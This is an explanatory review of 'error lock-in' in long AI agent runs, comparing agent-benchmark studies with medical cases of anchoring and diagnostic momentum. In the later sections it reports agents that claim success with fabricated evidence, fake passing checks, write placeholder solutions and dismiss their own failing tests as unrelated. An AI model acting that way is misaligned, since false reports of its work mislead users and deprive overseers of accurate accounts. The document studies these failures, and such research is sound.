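# Error lock-in in long AI agent runs and in the people who review them

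## What error lock-in is

Error lock-in occurs when an AI agent working on a long task settles on a mistaken belief early, builds on it, and passes a point after which it does not recover. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning, acting through tools such as a command line, and reading the results. "Belief" here means only a statement that the agent takes for granted in later steps. The person who reviews the agent's work can then adopt the same mistake. Doctors know the reviewer's side of this problem well because they often inherit each other's diagnoses, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from medicine.

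### A website in the wrong directory

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that each come with tests of the final result. In one run, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. It then had to commit the site, which means storing it in that history.

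At step 2 the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into it with `cd`, the command that changes the current directory. The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing, and the agent took the blank output for success. At step 6 it ran two Git commands, one to show the current branch (a line of development) and one to start a new branch called main. These also printed nothing, and the agent started on the site. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page in `/app`, the directory it had never left, without getting an error. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to prepare the files for the commit, and Git returned an error because `/app` was not a Git repository.

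A *step* is one turn of this loop and consists of a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The full sequence of steps is the run, or trajectory. Before each step, the model reads its *context*, the text containing the task, its earlier steps and their results. By step 10, the context contained a plan to enter the repository, a blank reply, and the first files written as though the plan had worked.

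Anyone who checks the work afterwards needs to consider two other records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the *execution log* from the *self-report*. The scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its commands, writes the log as each command runs; the agent doesn't write any of it. The self-report is the agent's closing message to the user about what it did and what resulted. If the GPT-5 agent had stopped at step 22, it could have accurately listed every page it had written, and a reader would have thought the repository held a finished site. The failed `cd` would have been in the log, twenty steps earlier, but it would have looked unimportant.

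### Three timestamps and two intervals

Zhao and colleagues mark three steps in each failed run and subtract them to get two intervals.

| Quantity | Meaning | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error, $t_{\rm err}$ | The error that determined the eventual failure, as annotators see it in hindsight | Step 2 |
| Lock-in, $t_{\rm lock}$ | The point after which no correct recovery appears | Step 6 |
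| First observable sign, $t_{\rm obs}$ | The first visible evidence of the error, if there is any | Step 23 |
| Fix window, $t_{\rm lock} - t_{\rm err}$ | How long recovery remained possible | 6 − 2 = 4 steps |
| Observability lag, $t_{\rm obs} - t_{\rm lock}$ | How long the error stayed hidden after lock-in | 23 − 6 = 17 steps |

The lag is sometimes negative, meaning that an error message appears before lock-in, while the agent can still act on it. The gap in the wrong-directory run is unusually wide, but decisive errors often come early. In half of the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the decisive error had occurred by step 7.

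Agents later repair many of their errors, so the decisive error need not be the first one in a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how to locate decisive errors, uses a counterfactual test that replaces the action at one step with a correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and assumes the rest of the run unfolds correctly. If the failure would then have become a success, that step contains a decisive error. More than one step can meet this condition, so the study looks for the earliest. Checking the directory at step 6 would probably have saved the website too, but step 2 came earlier.

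"Lock-in" is less final than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues call such errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible. An agent working in a terminal can still move finished files to another folder at step 7 or step 23, so only the agent's behaviour was locked in.

To find out how much chance of recovery remains, someone has to run the experiment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did so with coding agents on bug-fixing tasks. They rebuilt the exact state of the machine at chosen points in a failed run, let the same agent continue from there many times with fresh randomness, and counted the successes. The count estimates

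$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{steps remaining}),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of the run up to step $t$. In one run on the plotting library matplotlib, the agent made a routine file search at step 6 that turned its attention to the wrong class, a unit of code. Before that step 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did.

Shen and colleagues define the "point of no return" as the earliest step from which the upper 95% confidence bound on $V$ stays at or below 0.15. Across 47 failed runs of their main agent, the largest drop in $V$ came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return followed a median of 6 steps later. The bound still leaves room for a small chance of success, and it applies only to one agent with a given number of steps left.

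Their curves also give some reason to doubt that a failed run has a single decisive error. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no one step accounted for most of the loss. AI judges also read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them $V$ had not dropped at all. This does not overturn the labels from Zhao and colleagues, who used different tasks and had two people check every failed run. But the label "step 2" in the wrong-directory run comes from reading a transcript. Nobody restarted the agent from step 1 and from step 2 to measure how much the chance of success fell between them.

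### The reviewer's side

For a reviewer, lock-in is the point after which contrary evidence no longer changes the verdict. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a medical case that came close to it. A 44-year-old man arrived at hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy found evidence of vasculitis, inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, started him on steroids and a second immune-suppressing drug, and sent him home when he felt better.

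He continued to feel well for the next month, while successive MRI scans showed the masses progressing. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak or understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Reviewers who went back through the notes saw that the clinicians had gradually stopped describing the diagnosis as provisional in the chart, and stopped thinking of it that way, although no new test had justified the change.

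Four terms from medicine describe what can happen in a case like this.

*Anchoring* is relying too early and too heavily on some initial findings and then failing to adjust. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, for a heart attack and cannot use the conflicting data to revise the diagnosis.

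*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek information that supports what one already believes and to discount information that favours another explanation. The vasculitis team apparently took the patient's improvement on steroids as support for its diagnosis, which fits this description. As Newman-Toker points out, steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions. These include brain tumours with swelling around them.

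*Premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis early and then considering the alternatives less. Awanzo and Thompson list it as a bias. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, disagree. They regard it as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early, wrong hypothesis, and they blame the misleading information that led to that hypothesis.

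In *diagnostic momentum*, a provisional diagnosis becomes more firmly accepted as it passes from one clinician to the next. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (2015), a case report in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, describes a patient who was diagnosed with heart failure but had tuberculosis and died of it. The emergency doctor handed her over with the heart failure diagnosis, and the night doctor passed her on to the day team with heart failure on the problem list and no alternatives. On the third day, two junior doctors suggested a lung disease, but the senior physician dismissed the idea.

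The terms overlap, and doctors do not use them consistently. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* connects the ones that describe one person's thinking. A clinician who has anchored can still recover by looking for evidence for and against the first idea. Premature closure ends that search early, while confirmation bias lets it continue but skews what it finds. Momentum needs at least two people, and the later one may reason carefully from what the earlier one wrote down. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication*, another case report, attributes momentum to trust, because clinicians rely on earlier work by specialists and a tentative label becomes the next doctor's anchor. A person who reads an agent's self-report is in the same position as that next doctor.

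### Lock-in and justified persistence

Sticking with a first idea is often right. Newman-Toker considers vasculitis a reasonable initial working diagnosis because it explained all of the patient's recent symptoms. Treating it immediately was also reasonable, since vasculitis carries a significant risk of stroke. The team went wrong in how it handled the later scans.

Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise. For two competing explanations $A$ and $B$ and a new piece of evidence $E$,

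$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

The odds of $A$ against $B$ after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if $A$ is true than if $B$ is. As an example with invented numbers, let $A$ be vasculitis and $B$ a tumour, and suppose the first biopsy puts the probability of vasculitis at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

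| Evidence | Chance if vasculitis | Chance if tumour | Vasculitis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms improve on steroids | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91% |
| First follow-up scan shows growth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Second scan shows growth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Third scan shows growth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 28% |

The improvement on steroids barely moves the figure, because both explanations predict it. The first bad scan counts against vasculitis, yet vasculitis remains more than three times as likely as a tumour, and a doctor who keeps it as the leading diagnosis is reasoning correctly. That is justified persistence. A doctor who still writes "vasculitis" with the same confidence after the third scan has locked in. (The table treats the scans as independent. Real scans of the same masses are not, so each repeat would shift the odds somewhat less.)

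Keeping a hypothesis and declining to check it are separate decisions, though. At 77%, the doctor should still believe the diagnosis is vasculitis, but a 23% chance of a lethal tumour is good reason to consider another biopsy. Checking is more worthwhile when an error would do more harm and when the check is less burdensome, so it is usually justified well before changing one's mind is.

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, makes a similar point against some of the research on premature closure. When a case contains a misleading clue, he argues, any rational system would move towards the wrong diagnosis, including a program that computed the probabilities by Bayes' rule. But the order of the evidence would not change the program's answer. If the rows of the table are shuffled, the final figure is still 28%. A verdict that depends on which fact came first therefore suggests that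 the evidence was not weighed fairly. A bad outcome is much weaker evidence of this, since a careful reasoner with misleading evidence will sometimes be wrong, and Newman-Toker warns that hindsight distorts judgements about which misdiagnoses were preventable. The same caution applies to decisive errors in agent runs, because annotators pick them out already knowing that the run failed.

By this standard, the wrong-directory agent had learned almost nothing at step 2 about where it was. A blank reply to `cd` normally means success, because the command prints an error when the directory does not exist. But this agent had combined `cd` with a search for the repository. If such a search finds nothing, the combined command leaves the agent in its current directory and also prints nothing. A blank reply was therefore about as likely whether or not the search had found the repository.

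Step 6 is harder to excuse. Those two Git commands ordinarily print a branch name and a line confirming the switch when run inside a repository, and an error when run outside one. The blank reply in the published transcript is odd in either case, but whatever its cause, it was not a sign that the commands had succeeded. The agent could have used one step to run `pwd`, which prints the current directory, and learned where it was.

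## When errors enter, lock in and become visible

The wrong-directory run is one of 1,184 failures in which Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, lock-in and the first visible sign. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) marked the first mistake in a larger and more varied set of runs. Both groups found that false beliefs and bad plans start more failures than clumsy commands, and that a failing run can look normal for a long time. They differ on how many failures have a turning point.

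### How the annotators worked

Zhao and colleagues tested all 21 combinations of seven models and three scaffolds on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. This produced 1,794 usable runs, of which 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label. Their agreement on the three timestamps was at least 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree. Both people apparently started from the same draft, though, which may explain some of their agreement.

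Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs. Most of them (1,851) are Terminal-Bench runs, which they call computer use. Another 565 are software engineering runs, in which the agent fixes reported problems in real code projects, and 102 are analyses of biological data. A step counted as an error only if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to something, in a thought or an action, and was not merely reading.
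- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The *first mistake* is the earliest such step. Two annotators looked for it independently, agreeing on the step with a kappa of 0.73, and a third resolved their disagreements.

A first mistake therefore differs slightly from a decisive error. It should be identified without hindsight, and a run can contain one and still succeed. In the wrong-directory run, the two might well be different steps. The decisive error would be step 2, which determined the outcome, but the first mistake might be step 6, when the agent had better reason for doubt.

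The seven models that Zhao and colleagues used all date from 2025 and are old by now: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Coder 480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The software engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied came from five of those seven. Only their 102 science runs include newer models, up to GPT-5.5.

The two studies are also not independent. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) released a large collection of runs by those five models. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from that collection, and Rahman and colleagues also drew on it. Where the two studies agree, they may partly be describing the same runs.

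### Timing

The median failed run in Zhao and colleagues' data lasted 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in, and about 16 for the first visible sign in runs that showed one.

Agents had a median fix window of one step in which to recover, even though the medians of 7 and 12 are five steps apart. Both figures can be right, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Five invented runs with the same medians show how this happens.

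| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Median** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

The middle decisive error belongs to run C, and the middle lock-in to runs B and D. Subtracting one from the other compares different runs. (Averages do subtract properly. Here they are 11, 15.4 and 4.4.)

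The real fix windows are just as uneven. About 39% of decisive errors left no window, since the run locked in at the same step, while 44% left three steps or more, and 239 runs, a fifth of the total, stayed recoverable for more than ten. The median window is one step, but the spread is so wide that a warning three steps after the decisive error would still have been in time for a good share of the runs. Similarly, the nine steps between the median error and the median first sign are not the typical delay within a run.

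Rahman and colleagues report a median first mistake at step 7 for failed Terminal-Bench runs in the part of their data released as a benchmark. The match with Zhao and colleagues' result is less impressive than it looks because the two studies share runs. In software engineering, the first mistake did not come early: the median was step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps.

Their definition may push the software engineering figure later than it should be. Suppose an agent reads a file at step 4, gets the wrong idea, and edits the wrong function at step 14. An annotator who isn't allowed to mark a passive read will mark the edit, unless the agent wrote the idea down in between. When Shen and colleagues restarted agents from points inside failed bug-fixing runs, the step that most reduced the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of 47 runs. Of these 47 steps,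 81% were reads, but reads made up 75% of all steps, so reading is not especially dangerous in itself. Their agent was a different and smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, so this result can't correct the step-14 figure. But it suggests that a wrong idea can make an agent fail the task well before the idea affects the code.

### What sets off the failure

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

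| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | **57.9%** |
| False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| **Competence** | **32.8%** |
| Lacking knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0% |
| Sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% |
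| **Environment and other** | **9.4%** |

*Epistemic* errors here are those where the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. They were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, though their share ranged from 44% to 80%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced a false premise while trying to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It first tried `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The terminal returned a "not found" error, which meant that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to write to `/srv`. It created the directory in its home folder instead, set all the access rules there, and checked them carefully. That home folder was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator account, so the agent probably had the permissions it needed from the start.

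An annotator could reasonably have classified this case as misread output instead. The boundaries between the epistemic types are unclear, so the total of 57.9% is more reliable than the split within it.

Rahman and colleagues examined every mistake in a run, 6,967 in total, and separated *root* mistakes, which are new, from inherited ones, which follow from an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common kind at 45% of the total, but only 35% of them were root mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses. Reasoning and planning mistakes together made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. An engineer who counted errors in a log would therefore find more bad commands than any other kind of mistake, and many of them would be consequences of a bad idea several steps earlier.

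Inherited mistakes also accumulate. Root mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third, and a wrong step was far more likely than a correct one to be followed by another wrong step. These shares are approximate because language models classified the mistakes as root or inherited, and two of them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.64).

Successful runs often contain false claims too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, extracted every checkable claim from the written reasoning in 400 bug-fixing runs by four open-weight models, two of them dating from August and September 2026. A run contained 191 claims on average, and at least 9.6% of them were false. Of the runs that solved the task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. Often the agent discovered the truth in time, or its code did not depend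 on the claim.

The researchers traced 127 of 188 wrong patches (sets of code changes) to false claims, but only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs caused a defect. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 added a method to reject invalid settings and wrote that the program would call it on loading, but the program checked only the top level of its settings and never called the method. To test the causal link, the researchers replayed each run until just before submission and corrected one claim that had caused a defect. The agent then fixed the related defect 89% of the time. Only 11.5% of these corrections solved the whole task, partly because other defects remained.

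This is good evidence that false premises still cause failures in newer models. It also means that "validate your assumptions" is advice of limited use, since an agent with 191 claims in a run cannot check them all, and nearly all the false ones do not matter.

### Recovering and noticing

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. The share calculated from Rahman and colleagues' counts is much lower. Rahman and colleagues report two of the four numbers below, and the other two follow from their percentages.

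| | First mistake marked | No single mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 810 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

Only 30% of Rahman and colleagues' solved runs contain a first mistake. Much of the difference must come from the definitions. Zhao and colleagues counted any observable error in a successful run, including a mistyped command that the agent fixed at the next step, while Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that led away from a solution. Zhao and colleagues' 71% may also be somewhat high because most of their runs came from Li and colleagues, who had discarded successful runs of fewer than ten steps, and short successes are the most likely to be error-free. Zhao and colleagues filled gaps in the collection with their own runs, which may have included some short successes.

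Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use (terminal work). About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake came from computer use, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that domain.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. Software projects usually have tests, and a failing test exposes a mistake the agent missed. Many terminal tasks have no comparable check. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty and many other ways, and nobody varied the feedback while holding the task fixed.

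They also used language models to check whether the agent ever acknowledged its first mistake in its later reasoning. In 38.5% of runs it never did. When it did, an error message had usually prompted it, and agents caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. Software engineering agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of runs but mostly recovered anyway, while computer-use agents usually noticed it but mostly failed to recover.

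Noticing an error seems to have made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. In software engineering, agents that noticed and agents that did not recovered equally often. In computer use, the recovery rates were 18% for agents that noticed and 16% for those that did not. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery and noticing results as directional because the samples are smaller than those for the taxonomy.

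Zhao and colleagues found error signals in similar shares of successful and failed runs, 74% and 72%. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, presumably counting only those with a signal. In the failed runs, they responded to at least one before lock-in only 37% of the time.

The studies disagree partly over what counts as noticing an error. Rahman and colleagues would record an agent as noticing if it wrote that something had gone wrong, even if it then carried on as before. Zhao and colleagues seem to have looked for a change in what the agent did. Their comparison also favours successful runs, which never lock in, so a response at any step can count, whereas in a failed run only a response before lock-in can. And because annotators placed lock-in after the last point at which they saw a chance of recovery, a good response would tend to delay lock-in or make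 the run a success. A fairer comparison would probably still show some gap, but 92 against 37 is likely to exaggerate it.

Successful recoveries were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the length of a repair and reconsidering the diagnosis when the cap is reached. That might help, although harder errors presumably take longer to repair whatever the agent does.

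### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues sorted all the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. Only 18% ended soon after that point.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
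| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent that repairs the wrong problem has detected a failure but misdiagnosed its cause. It makes one sensible-looking fix after another, and these fixes used more steps than anything else.

Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps and found that success rates rose quickly up to about 40 steps and then flattened. GPT-5 solved 47% of tasks with a limit of 40 steps and 47% with 150 or more, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 38% to 42%.

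In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success by claiming a result and backing it with invented evidence. This is more than the 15% in the table because fabrication often accompanied another main behaviour. In 84% of cases, it began at or after lock-in, and the median onset was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate in response to failures they can no longer recover from.

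The timing fits that conclusion, but if annotators put lock-in at the point where recovery stopped, the fabrication may sometimes be what stopped it. An agent that has just invented a result has no further reason to look for the real one. Restarting agents from just before they fabricated would help separate these explanations.

Rahman and colleagues found the same behaviour, though they hadn't planned to look for it. Agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or faked a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic test that could catch them.

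"Fabrication" can also include honest mistakes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 runs in which experimenters deliberately broke the tools that four agents were using. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a specific wrong answer, stated confidently. One agent received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Such answers were most common, at 38%, when the tool returned incomplete but plausible data. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table may report a wrong total without trying to cover up a failure. Errors like this enter with the data, so the finding that fabrication starts at lock-in should not be extended to them.

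Someone who opened only the last step of a failed run would usually see nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues call a failure *silent* if the agent did not solve the task but the last step, taken by itself, looks correct. By this measure, 84.1% of failed software engineering and computer-use runs were silent. That figure includes failed runs in which annotators marked no mistake anywhere, which count as silent by definition. Leaving those runs out lowers the share to roughly 72%.

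### Failures with no turning point

The 588 failed runs without a first mistake make up 43% of the failures that Rahman and colleagues studied. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. The study's figures for recovery and noticing exclude these runs.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, marked a decisive error and a lock-in step in each of their 1,184 failed runs, many of which probably came from the same collection. Their annotators had no option to answer that a run had no such step.

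A run could fail without a first mistake in at least three ways. The agent may make many slightly poor choices, none bad enough to mark as a mistake. Shen and colleagues' experiments support this. They saw a gradual decline in most failed runs of their main agent and in 40 of 60 failed runs of a second, smaller one. Or the agent may make a reasonable choice that turns out badly. Rahman and colleagues' rule would not count such a choice as a mistake, while a hindsight rule would mark it as decisive. Or the task may be too hard for the agent, which makes no mistake but never finds the solution.

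Strict lock-in, where one early error settles the outcome, describes some failures much better than others. The median decisive error, at step 7, is best read as where annotators put the turning point when they had to choose one. If a run declined slowly, an instruction to go back and fix the first error may not identify any particular error.

### Models of late 2026

The closest measurements on current models come from two benchmarks that give an agent a series of connected coding requests and withhold the test results. They measure whether an undetected error persists and whether the agent notices it. Neither records the step where the decisive error or lock-in occurs, so they provide no direct counterpart to Zhao and colleagues' medians.

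In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. Each agent kept the same session and its own code throughout. The agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 23% if they had failed it. Hard tasks could produce this gap on their own, so the researchers also compared agents on the same stage of the same task. The rates were then 73% and 29%. Weaker agents fail earlier stages more often, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Of 525 runs with a failed stage, 14 ended with the whole feature working.

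On FeatureArc, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, was 95.2%. In the older runs, 38.5% of agents never noticed, but many of them had an error message to react to, whereas agents on FeatureArc had usually finished the stage believing that it worked. The higher figure therefore does not mean that agents have become less observant. A better comparison is with the one in seven older runs in which an agent caught its mistake unprompted. When agents on FeatureArc did notice an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages, so noticing appears to have helped more than Rahman and colleagues found.

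The agents also tended to dismiss test failures. In 367 stages the agent's own last test failed, and in 321 of them it declared the failure unrelated to its changes or older than them. Running the same test on the original code would have shown whether the agent was right, but it did this in only 23 stages.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, again including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests. The agents failed 3.5% to 9.3% of new requests, depending on the model, when no earlier request was still failing beneath them. But on average they finished 51% of the chains with everything working.

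 Mistakes rarely went away once they were in. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model.

Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as those that built on working code. Some of these requests were harder, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran them on the human developers' correct code, where they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when the code they built on was not broken and 78.1% when three or more earlier requests had failed. Agents did nearly as well on their own code as on human code once tests had confirmed that it worked, so agent-written code was not the problem in itself.

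Each request in these chains started a new conversation, and the agent had no memory of the earlier ones. The mistake must therefore have carried over through the code rather than through the agent's earlier reasoning. In a single long run, the agent can see both the flawed work and its own earlier account of it.

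## Why errors in the context lead to more errors

The simplest account of why long runs fail treats every step as a separate gamble. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and one wrong step is enough to ruin the run, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n.$$

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps would complete 76% of 27-step runs and 37% of 100-step runs. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated had a median length of 27 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length at which success drops to one half, $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$. This length is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

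Sinha and colleagues state the formula's two assumptions: the agent never corrects a mistake, and its error rate stays constant whatever happened earlier. The first is often false for real agents, since many successful runs contain a mistake that the agent overcame. The second matters more here. If a mistake left in the context makes the next one more likely, $e$ rises during the run, and an agent's accuracy on its first few steps poorly predicts its accuracy on the rest.

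### A chain with two states

Rahman and colleagues measured how often a wrong step follows a correct one ($a$) and how often a wrong step follows another wrong one ($b$). These two probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. The other rows of the table follow from $a$ and $b$.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step, $a$ | 3.0% | 5.3% |
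| Wrong after a wrong step, $b$ | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps, $1/(1-b)$ | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average streak of correct steps, $1/a$ | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps, $a/(a+1-b)$ | 4.8% | 11.2% |

A step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Streaks of wrong steps are still usually short, because a streak ends with probability $1-b$ at every step, where $b$ is the chance that a wrong step is followed by another. In computer use, only 7% of streaks would reach six steps. Five steps after a mistake, the chance of a wrong step would be down to 15%, not far above the average of 11%.

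Yet agents failed in about four fifths of the computer-use runs that contained at least one mistake. The chain can't explain this by itself, because in the chain an agent returns to correct steps within two or three turns.

The explanation is that annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so a step can be labeled correct even when it builds on something false. In the wrong-directory run, an annotator could reasonably have marked all sixteen page-writing steps as correct, because each was sensible given the agent's persistent false belief that it was inside the repository. A better model would therefore need another variable for whether a belief or file is still corrupted, and the outcome of the run would depend more on that variable than on the latest step.

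This also makes silent failures less mysterious. In computer use, 87.6% of failed runs ended on a correct-looking step. The chain gives almost the same figure, 88.8%, for a step picked at random. Most steps look correct, so most last steps do too. (In software engineering the share was 70.7%, well below the chain's 95%, so failed runs there ended on a visible mistake more often than chance would suggest.)

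### Hard runs and easy runs

The 11-fold and 14-fold ratios also exaggerate how much one mistake causes the next, because they pool easy runs with hard ones. More than half of the computer-use runs, which had a median length of about 24 steps, contained no mistake. If every step had carried the same 5.3% risk, only 27% of 24-step runs would have contained no mistake, so the risk must have been concentrated in some of the runs.

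In an extreme case, differences in difficulty between runs could produce the error rates measured for computer use even if no step influenced any other. Suppose that 19% of all steps come from hard runs, in which every step has a 58.1% chance of being wrong regardless of earlier steps, and the other 81% come from easy runs with no wrong steps. In the pooled data, a step would then be wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step and 5.3% of the time after a correct one, matching the measured rates.

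The real runs were less extreme. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes in at most about 1,100 runs of around 30 steps each, so fewer than a third of the steps in a typical flawed run were wrong. Mistakes must therefore have clustered within runs as well. But a hard stretch, such as one that requires a tool the agent doesn't know how to use, would also produce a cluster. Separating the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of difficulty requires an experiment that changes the history but keeps the task the same.

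### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment on a task with very easy steps. They gave language models a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

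They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Even with a flawless history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start because of the length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They explain that training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

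This is the cleanest evidence in this area that past errors cause new ones, because only the correctness of the history changed. It is harder to tell how much this effect matters for agents. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent might also do this because the task was too hard for it, so these percentages are weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures.

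In the running-total task, the planted errors are answers to earlier turns. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) instead planted wrong answers to the question the model was about to answer. In one version, the user suggests the wrong answer. In the other, the earlier conversation shows the model giving that answer one or more times, and the user then asks the question again without commenting on the earlier answers.

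On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and 37% when the wrong answer appeared in the model's own earlier turns. Repeated mistakes lowered accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

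When seven small models answered graduate-level science questions wrongly, they mostly copied the mistake planted in their context. Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would pick the planted one a third of the time. Nam and colleagues found that 45% to 87% of the models' wrong answers matched the planted mistake after two repetitions, and 75% to 99% after ten. The planted answers were random wrong options, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

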